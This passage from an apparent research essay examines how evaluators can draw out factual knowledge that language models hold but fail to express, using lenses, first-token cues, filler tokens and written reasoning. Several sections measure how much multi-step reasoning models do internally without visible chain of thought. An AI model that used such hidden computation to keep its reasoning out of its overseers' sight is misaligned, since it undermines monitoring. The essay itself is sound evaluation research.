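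Because the logit lens is often inaccurate in middle layers, Gao repeated the measurement with a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. The share in Qwen hardly changed. Widening the cut-off from the top ten to the top 100 lowered the share to 65%. Removing the final normalisation step had no effect, but this step mainly rescales the hidden state, which would not change the order of the tokens.

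The last control was judging whether a text is positive or negative, a task that requires no factual recall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that did not reach the top ten before the last layer.

| Model | Factual questions | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 49.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8 | 100 |

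Gao concludes from the first two rows that late appearance is specific to facts, and sets the last two aside because Pythia and Gemma could not do the second task. But the last two rows show a flaw in the measurement, which counts an answer that never enters the top ten as appearing at the last layer. A model that cannot do a task therefore scores 100%. Many of the factual answers that seem to appear late may also never have appeared, since Qwen2.5-7B preferred the correct answer on only 22% of the factual questions.

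The tuned lens does not remove this problem, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If that output is wrong, the lens should miss the right answer too. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model had a share of only 37%, perhaps because it got more questions right. Jiang and colleagues, who separated right outputs from wrong ones, found that the tuned lens usually showed correct answers from about layer 20 of 32.

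Even an answer that does become readable late may exist earlier in another form or at another token. Hochman and colleagues traced the computation of facts through the subject's hidden states, but a lens on the last token can show only information that has already reached that token.

Activation patching could show whether a model computes an answer late or computes it early and only later translates it into words. A researcher would take questions that the model answers correctly, copy the last token's state at each layer into the model's run on a different question, and record the lowest layer at which the copied state makes the model give the original answer. If that layer is 18 but the lens cannot read the answer until layer 28, the model had computed the answer by layer 18 and translated it into words in later layers.

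Late computation would do no harm in either case for a question about a single fact, because the model needs the answer only when the last layer has finished. It would matter in a two-hop question, where the model has to do another lookup afterwards.

### Supplying the first token of the right answer

If many errors come from a bad start, supplying the right first token should correct them. Sok and colleagues tested this on 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue greedily, a method they call first-token cueing. The English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, three collections of short factual questions. The main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

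Another model graded the responses. Its grades matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200, and nearly all its mistakes were marking correct responses as wrong. The table shows five of the 16 models.

| Model | Questions missed without the cue (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
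| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

The cue repaired between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model, and between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue repaired about the same share of them. Sok and colleagues also looked for the shortest beginning of the right answer that would repair each error. In 13 of the 16 models, this was most often a single token, even for answers of five or more tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19% of the errors remained even when the response began with the complete answer, so no cue could have repaired them all.

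The cue worked best when the right token had already ranked near the top without it. Averaged over the models, the cue fixed 66% of errors in which the token had ranked second to fifth, and 30% of those in which the token had ranked below 1,000.

The controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 points on average. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a plausible but wrong first token from the model's leading candidates lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The generic opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the 8B model's accuracy by less than a point. None of these controls shows that the models had stored the answers. A wrong first token makes a right answer less likely, although the models sometimes still reached it later in the response, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected even if they had not stored the fact.

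### How much the cue gives away

The method's main limitation is that the first token gives information about the answer. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. In every model, the gain was largest when the first token had four or more characters. Cueing helped in all seven languages tested, but least in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

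To separate recognition from guessing, they designed a crossed-cue test:

1. Take questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely candidates.
2. Pair questions with the same type of answer, such as two about places, and give each question its own right first token and its partner's.
3. Compare how confidently the model continues each start, using pairs in which it had originally given both tokens similar probabilities.

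Each token serves once as a right cue and once as a wrong one, so tokens that are easy to continue don't bias the comparison. If the cue only narrowed the choice, the model should continue right and wrong cues with equal confidence. The four models tested continued the right cue more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

The preference is too consistent to be luck, but it is modest. Suppose a model recognised the right start in a share r of questions and preferred either start equally often in the rest. Then

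r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.60 to 0.67

which puts r between about 20% and 33%. Recognising a start also requires less than knowing the fact. A model that knew only that the 1900 Olympics took place in France might continue "P" more confidently than "L".

Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with the models' own written reasoning. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted an error as solved if any of the 16 answers was right. For the 8B model, reasoning solved 77% of the errors that the cue repaired, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue repaired about 60% of the errors that reasoning solved and 27% to 34% of those that reasoning did not solve.

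This overlap is good evidence that the models could reach many of the cued answers without help. It is weaker evidence that they had stored the facts, because one success in 16 is an easy standard to meet and both methods will tend to succeed on easy questions. Sok and colleagues attribute the one-in-16 criterion to Calderon and colleagues, whose own test of knowledge is much stricter.

First-token errors are partly a matter of timing, because the network can compute how a start continues only after it has chosen that start. If timing were the main cause, looking ahead should help. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, complete an answer from each, and keep the answer with the highest total probability. Accuracy under strict text matching rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of questions. When the model's own first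 character was wrong, it continued the right character more confidently than its own in only 40% of cases. Most of these errors therefore seem to persist because the model assigns its wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, even when both are complete.

### Right starts that end in wrong answers

Yeom and colleagues summed the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer, and called an error a commitment failure if the sum was at least 20%. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. But in about 80% of these failures, the model wrote an acceptable first token and then continued with a wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

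The measure probably overstates how often the right answer was available. It counts the probability of "Adam" as support for Adam Smith, even if the model was going to answer Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues also marked a response wrong if it did not contain one of the listed answers, so a correct answer in an unlisted form can look like one that started right and ended wrong. They measured 44.7% accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA and NQ-Open combined. Sok and colleagues, using a different prompt and a model as grader, found 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open.

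Cases like Saint Basil's Cathedral, where the model wrote a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to right ones, made up 3% to 10% of all errors. In instruction-tuned models, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size, from about 0.3 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models of all sizes, it stayed near 0.3.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

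Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between questions worded close to the source and questions in everyday language, which seems odd if wording can affect the choice of the first token. They ran 104 tests, comparing four pairs of question types for 13 models, with and without thinking, and applied a strict correction for the number of tests.

Comparing the success rates of two wordings does not show how many answers changed, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right. The table shows two imaginary models, each tested on 100 facts with two wordings.

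| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 70 | 50 |
| Right only under the first | 0 | 20 |
| Right only under the second | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong under both | 30 | 10 |
| **Score with the first wording** | 70 | 70 |
| **Score with the second wording** | 70 | 70 |
| **Facts whose result flips** | 0 | 40 |

If b facts are right only under the first wording and c only under the second, the two scores differ by b − c, while the number of flips is b + c. For both models, b − c is zero. An evaluator who used only one wording would give X and Y the same score, but one who required a correct answer under both would credit X with 70 facts and Y with 50.

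Rewording a question can turn a model's wrong answer into a right one, but it lowered scores overall in two studies. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on reworded questions from ARC, a set of school science questions. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by about 6 to 10 points. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five ways, then tested 34 models on the reworded questions. Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. In both studies, part of the fall could come from rewordings that were less clear than the originals.

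The studies are compatible. Calderon and colleagues show that neither style of wording was clearly easier on average, while the others show that individual answers can change with the wording.

Some flips would also occur even if wording had no effect. A model that answers correctly 60% of the time under either wording passes Calderon and colleagues' majority rule in about 59% of runs, so its results under the two wordings differ about 48% of the time by chance. To attribute flips to phrasing, an evaluator has to compare them with the flips that occur when the model gets the same wording twice.

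### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Sometimes the prompt changes the score without changing whether the answer is right. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. On the harder part of ARC, it first scored each open model by the probability it gave to the listed options. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the meaning of the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

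Changing the scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. On a cybersecurity test described in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when the model wrote its answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with the first method and 85.9% with the second.

Probability scoring is sensitive to phrasing because it measures the probability of one exact wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rephrased the options of multiple-choice questions and kept the most probable version of each. This raised the probabilities of right and wrong options almost equally, but the small differences still changed accuracy. It fell by 1.9 points in one test, where wrong options gained slightly more, and rose by 4.0 points in another, where right options gained slightly more.

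Lunardi and colleagues probably encountered a format failure. They took each model's most probable token as its answer. Six models of very different sizes scored almost identically on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. One would expect this pattern if each model chose the same option number for every question, in which case the scores would measure a response habit instead of knowledge.

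Even with better scoring, changing the template can change whether a model's answer is right. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. The share with consistent results was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These shares don't directly measure stable knowledge, because they include questions that a model always gets wrong.

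## What extra computation before the answer can repair

Rewording a question or changing the answer format barely changes how much computation the model does before it answers. A tester can increase that computation by letting the model write out its reasoning, or by placing filler tokens with no relevant content, commonly the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Both methods can turn wrong answers into right ones, but they add different things to the computation.

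### How long a chain of steps can be

Each hidden state depends only on states one layer below, so in a model with L layers, the first output token depends on at most L layers in sequence, however long the prompt is. Adding 300 filler tokens or a second copy of the prompt lets the model do much more computation in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of layers that can run in sequence.

A token that the model writes goes back in at the bottom. The first written token can depend on L layers in sequence, and the next can depend on those and L more. After N written tokens, the number of layers in sequence behind the answer is at most

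(N + 1) × L

A model with 32 layers that writes 10 tokens before answering can apply up to 352 layers in sequence, 32 for each written token and 32 for the answer. The sequence continues through a written token only if the choice of that token depends on the computation before it. A model told to count "1 2 3" before it answers writes the same tokens for every question, so they carry no result back to the lower layers.

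Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count simple operations, such as adding two numbers, instead of layers. For Gemma 3 27B, they put the longest chain within one pass at no more than

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. The second term is there because attention has to sum over T tokens, and summing them in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Extending a 100-token prompt with 300 filler tokens raises log₂ T by 2 and the limit by 40 operations, or about a third of one percent. For practical purposes, filler adds no depth.

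Theory is less helpful on whether a given question needs more depth than a model has. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that an L-layer transformer fails to apply L functions in sequence if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the input. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit values, the left side is 65,536. Even with a single layer, the input would need 2²⁵⁶ tokens to meet the condition. The paper uses the theorem only as conceptual motivation.

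*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer network needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops, unless the network is very large relative to its input. Models with more layers may need fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle follow twice as many hops with the same amount of text.

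### Writing and filler in the "Imagine" question

In the earlier example, the model identifies John Lennon at layer 20 but can look up his wife only in layer 10. If it writes "John Lennon" before answering, the name becomes part of the input and layer 10 can use it. Filler tokens cannot make the name available to layer 10, because any filler token after the question can read at that layer only what layer 9 produced at "Imagine", before the model had identified Lennon.

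Writing out the intermediate answer also changes its form. If a model succeeds after writing Lennon's name, its original representation of Lennon may have formed too late for the second lookup, or it may have been in a form that the lookup couldn't use.

Filler could still help in two ways, the simpler of which is by providing more token positions for computation. Each layer runs once per position, so extra positions let the network look up the same stored facts several times in parallel and keep the results separate. Without filler, the network may have to gather information from the question, do the second lookup and prepare the output in a single hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

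The other possibility is that the network looks up several candidates in advance. Filler columns might retrieve the wives of a few famous singers in the early layers, before the network identifies who performed "Imagine". Once it has identified Lennon, attention in the later layers could select the matching wife. This would let the network answer without added depth even when it identifies the bridge entity late, because it would already have retrieved Yoko Ono.

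### Two, three and four hops without writing

According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a model's written reasoning with periods, and later work found that small transformers could learn to use such filler only with special training. Ryan Greenblatt then showed that recent commercial models benefit from filler without that training.

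In Greenblatt's test from January 2026, the model must immediately answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Some add a third step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's date of birth.

Greenblatt chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The facts in each question are mostly unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have learned the combination from a single text. The dataset also avoids trivial hops, such as from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson, because the phrase is almost another name for him. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could reason in writing.

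The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

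The four-hop result suggests a limit on depth. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 60% chance of getting past each additional hop, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop questions. Its actual three-hop score is close to 36%, but its four-hop score is far below 22%. The comparison is rough because the longer questions also combine different kinds of fact.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a prompt with tables listing every possible fact for each hop. When the problem and tables were repeated, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So it has enough layers to do four lookups in sequence when it can copy each result from the prompt. Looking up a fact from memory may take more layers, or may work only in some of them.

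A related test suggests that the questions are hard because their steps depend on each other. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, which it can retrieve in parallel. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right 36% of the time.

Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores. No setting turns off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its response and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. But the service that relayed the requests might sometimes have failed to return the reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate from a problem like this at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four hops are good evidence against hidden reasoning, because a model using it should have solved many of those questions too.

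These scores may also understate how well the models would handle "Imagine". Most of Greenblatt's bridges are numbers, and Yang and colleagues found that models combined facts far less often when the bridge was a year than when it was a country.

### Newer models

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured unwritten reasoning on a wider range of tasks, testing 14 models on 43 benchmarks. It estimated how long people need for the tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019 and would reach about seven minutes by 2028 if that trend continues.

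*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes and reports large gains on tasks that need sequential reasoning, including multi-hop lookup. The estimate is loose because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks hard enough to show where its limit is.

An informal test shows what Astra can do on a single chain of facts. Each question started from a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The tester then made the question longer by describing the capital less and less directly. Each model answered each version 20 or 50 times, and the API reported no reasoning tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

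| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 30 | 100 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 0 | 70 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4 | 62 |
| The same, with Ulm as the birthplace of Albert Einstein | 0 | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell with every added step, so it still has a limit, though well beyond the two or three hops that earlier models could handle. A single family of questions is not enough to locate that limit exactly.

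Greater depth may not be the reason. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If Astra runs the same layers more than once, as the small looped networks did, it may retrieve more facts in sequence than an ordinary network of the same depth. This would fit the timing hypothesis, but Astra differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides its architecture, so comparing the two does not test the hypothesis.

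### What the network does over filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues studied filler in two open models, which let them inspect the hidden states. The table shows percent accuracy without filler and with the best or nearly the best filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
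| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler before the question did not help. This is what the causal mask predicts, since those tokens cannot draw on the question.

One of the sums was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens and could read the first number most clearly in the first few filler columns and the second in later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the sum was missing but both numbers were usually still readable, so the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

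To test whether the model uses these columns, the team ran it on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced what later tokens could read from one question's filler columns with what they could read from the other's. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. In sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 columns where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing them all. This is strong evidence that the filler columns hold results the model relies on.

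The equations show how filler can help with a sequential task. Without filler, the model worked through the intermediate values in order from lower to higher layers, in the column that produced the answer. With filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many columns. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler nearly doubled accuracy without lengthening the chain, so DeepSeek V3 must already have had enough layers for many of the problems it failed. Brauer and colleagues note that they made the comparison visually and on a single task.

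These results support the idea that filler gives the model more token positions in which to compute. They provide little evidence about whether models also use filler to explore several answers at once, because the questions name each fact directly and leave little to guess. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) suggest in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that models may do this, but they call the idea speculative and have no direct evidence for it.

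### When filler does not help

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic problems and on multiplying four-digit numbers, with a count to 100 as filler. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of them:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.0 | −2.3 |
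| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |

The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less certain because the team could not place the filler in the model's response through the API. This may have affected the selection of answers.

The kind of filler also matters in some models. On multiplication, the kinds that lowered Qwen3-235B's score most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. This drop is unrelated to whether the model could compute the product.

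One of their controls weakens the case for hidden computation. When they blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, filler still improved performance on multiplication without worked examples. Those tokens had no access to the question, so the model could not have used them to work on it. Filler may instead have helped by changing the answer's position or how attention was distributed. An improvement with filler is therefore not enough to show that a model used the tokens to reason.

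Leviathan and colleagues, in their study of prompt repetition, found no benefit from padding prompts with periods. The tasks seem to matter more here than the symbol or the model. Many of their tasks were multiple-choice questions or required finding an item in a list, whereas filler has helped most on problems that require holding several intermediate values. The symbol is probably not the reason, since dots helped DeepSeek V3 in Brauer and colleagues' tests. Leviathan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3, so differences between models may not fully explain the result either. Models do differ, though, and Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points from filler on the letter task and nothing on addition. Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the combination of model, task, filler and worked examples, so a null result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

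### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Written reasoning also helps with questions that have no intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out.

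The team asked three models 1,000 questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled 100 answers per question with thinking on and off. With thinking, more questions had at least one right answer among the 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the number nearly doubled. Questions labelled as requiring several steps or reasoning did not benefit more than the others, though there were few such questions.

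Reasoning text may help by giving the model more computation, whatever the text contains. To test this, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On the Pennington question, the model gave the right year only when the phrase was repeated.

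The repeated phrase is filler and adds only columns. The researchers supplied the text, and no token in it depended on the model's computation, so the paper's description of extra tokens as a way past the depth limit of a single pass cannot explain this result. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% in another of the paper's analyses. If those figures are comparable, the meaningless text produced 77% of the gain on one collection and 87% on the other, which is more than one would expect given the paper's emphasis on the content of the reasoning. But the paper's main measure is success over many attempts, and there the meaningless text did clearly worse than ordinary thinking.

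The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which the paper calls factual priming. The team extracted the facts from each reasoning text, removed those that restated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest. These lists helped much more than meaningless text of similar length, even with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, a list of facts with thinking on worked as well as the full reasoning.

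Some of the benefit may have come from lists that still mentioned the answer, because the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. In the main example from *Thinking to Recall*, the model could not name the 10th king of Nepal without thinking, but it succeeded when it had a list of the first nine. The paper says that recalling the nine kings primes the network for the tenth. But the list also removes the need to count, which leaves the model with the easier question of who came after the ninth king.

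Recalled facts can be false. The team used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning text. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right for 41.4% of texts with no false facts and 26.4% of texts with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference is because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers.

The team therefore also compared the two groups within each question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line, whose slope was 0.84 on one collection and 0.86 on the other. They take a slope below 1 as evidence of harm. But random error in the success rates would also lower the slope, and some rates came from as few as 10 texts. A false fact plausibly misleads the model, but a better test would insert one into an otherwise correct text and check whether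 the answer changes.

Choosing only reasoning texts whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This required checking the facts against outside sources, so these gains do not measure what the model could do alone.

Models may also recall less than they could because their training taught them to reason about other things. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that telling them to think step by step helped them recall facts, although they didn't need to be told this for mathematics or coding. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to reason better when recalling facts.

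### Retrieving an answer or deriving it

When thinking corrects a wrong answer, the model may have retrieved a stored link from the question to the right answer, or it may have derived the answer from other facts. The correction alone therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the answer.

A model that writes "John Lennon" and then "Yoko Ono" derives the answer to the combined question from two separate facts, so its parameters don't have to link "Imagine" directly to Ono. Its success shows that it knew both facts and could combine them in writing. When the question asks for a single fact, such as where Oasis played their first gig, it is harder to tell whether the model recalled the answer or derived it, because it might infer the club from the band's home city.

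Calderon and colleagues consider retrieval the simpler explanation for single facts, since a model that has stored an answer does not need to derive it. GPT-5-mini's recovery rates, 52% for encoded facts and 19% for others, support this, though not decisively. If derivation works equally often in both groups, it accounts for at most 19 of the 52 percentage points. But encoded facts are probably about subjects on which the model has stored more information, which would make them easier to derive.

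Testing a model with thinking enabled on facts that postdate its training data would show how often thinking succeeds by derivation or guessing alone. These questions would need to closely resemble the other test questions, because a year is much harder to derive than a nationality.

Changing a premise in the model's reasoning can help show whether an individual answer was derived from that premise or retrieved directly. If the reasoning says that Oasis came from Manchester, a tester can change this to Liverpool and let the model continue. An answer derived from the city should change to a Liverpool club, while a retrieved one should more often stay the same. The test is imperfect because a false statement could also interfere with retrieval.

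If a model corrects its answer after meaningless text, that is better evidence of retrieval than if it does so after ordinary thinking, because meaningless text contains no premises from which to derive the answer. The model could still have derived the answer internally, as models can when they compute sums over filler tokens. Retrieval is the more plausible explanation for the year of Pennington's induction, which hardly follows from anything else a model is likely to know, but a single correct answer could also be a lucky guess between 2018 and 2019.

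## How an evaluation should estimate latent capability

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction when it answered immediately, and the right year after a long stretch of meaningless text. Whether the model "can" answer the question depends on which attempt an evaluator counts. Every capability score depends on access conditions, which are the format of the prompt, the computation the model may do before it answers, any cues and any extra training. Latent capability is what a model can do under a stated set of these conditions, whether or not it does so by default, so it is undefined unless the evaluator states them.

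### Competence and performance

Psychologists have the same problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to machines a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't expect the toys to fall. When researchers showed them puppet displays instead, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

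Removing a constraint can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. A constraint the researchers did not think to remove could still explain the failure, and the same is true when a model fails a question under several prompts.

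Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied task demands, which are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, turning sums into word problems makes an arithmetic test depend on reading too. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared having the models write an answer with having them choose from given answers. They also compared asking a model which word was likely to come next with reading off the probability it gave to the right word.

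The less demanding method usually gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding method detected the ability earlier.

Part of this pattern may come from guessing. A model with no ability still chooses the right option some of the time but almost never writes the right answer, so the gap between choosing and writing would be largest in the weakest models anyway. This does not apply to grammar judgments, where both methods had the model pick one of two sentences and a guesser would score 50% with either. The gap shrank with model size there too, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and in two model families the gap hardly changed. The result was clearer for next-word prediction, which has no options to guess from.

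Competence that no realistic user can reach may not matter to a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions. It has little use for knowledge that emerges only after days of expert prompting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in its guidelines on elicitation (2024) that tests for dangerous abilities have to look for competence that is harder to reach, because people may fine-tune an openly released or stolen model. Many users will also try many approaches, and a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps most of the ability.

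These reasons do not cover every intervention. An experimenter must already know that Lennon is the bridge entity to insert the hidden state for "John Lennon", and must already know the answer to supply its first token. Such tests help to explain a failure, but they do not show that the model could tell anyone something new. Unlimited fine-tuning can teach a model facts it never had. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which methods count and how much effort to allow for each.

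### A test sequence for a failed item

When a model answers a question incorrectly, an evaluator can try the seven things listed in the table, ordered roughly by how much they reveal or change. An unlearned fact is one that postdates the model's training data, so the model cannot have stored it.

| Step | What success shows | What failure leaves open | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each fact alone | The model has encoded each fact | Another wording or a source passage might bring the fact out | Unlearned facts of the same kind |
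| Reorder or repeat the prompt | The layout of the prompt contributed to the error | The answer may form too late in the layers | Padding of the same length |
| Allow thinking | The model can retrieve or derive the answer | The model may hold the fact but find no cue for it | Meaningless text of the same length, and unlearned facts |
| Offer options | The model prefers the right option to the others | The model may still produce the answer to an open question | The options without the question, and unlearned facts |
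| Supply the first token | The model can complete the answer from a hint | A wrong answer may still outweigh the right one | A wrong first token |
| Patch a hidden state | Later layers can use the right intermediate answer | The patch may be at the wrong layer or in the wrong form | The state of an unrelated entity |
| Fine-tune on separate items | Training can improve access to facts it did not teach | The training may have been too short or of the wrong kind | Unlearned facts |

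Unlearned facts appear so often because they measure how much each step helps a model guess answers it doesn't know. If a model correctly answers 10% of questions about unlearned facts when it sees the options or thinks at length, roughly 10% of the facts it lacks will look accessible in the main test. The estimate holds only if the unlearned facts are as easy to guess as those in the main test.

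Asking the model for each fact separately shows whether many of its failures come from missing facts. Biran and colleagues did this to find two-hop errors that did not come from missing facts. If the model fails to give a fact when asked for it alone, the evaluator can place the question after a passage from the fact's source, as Calderon and colleagues did.

Changing the prompt can fix an error without adding information. Putting the passage first in the prompt raised scores by almost 15 points in Ok and Lee's tests, and repeating the prompt helped significantly in 47 of Leviathan and colleagues' 70 comparisons.

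Thinking recovered up to 65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking on, models trained to think became more consistent and gave the right answer in a larger share of their responses to the same question. This is the opposite of what would happen if written reasoning helped only by making a model's answers more varied, and so more likely to include the right one.

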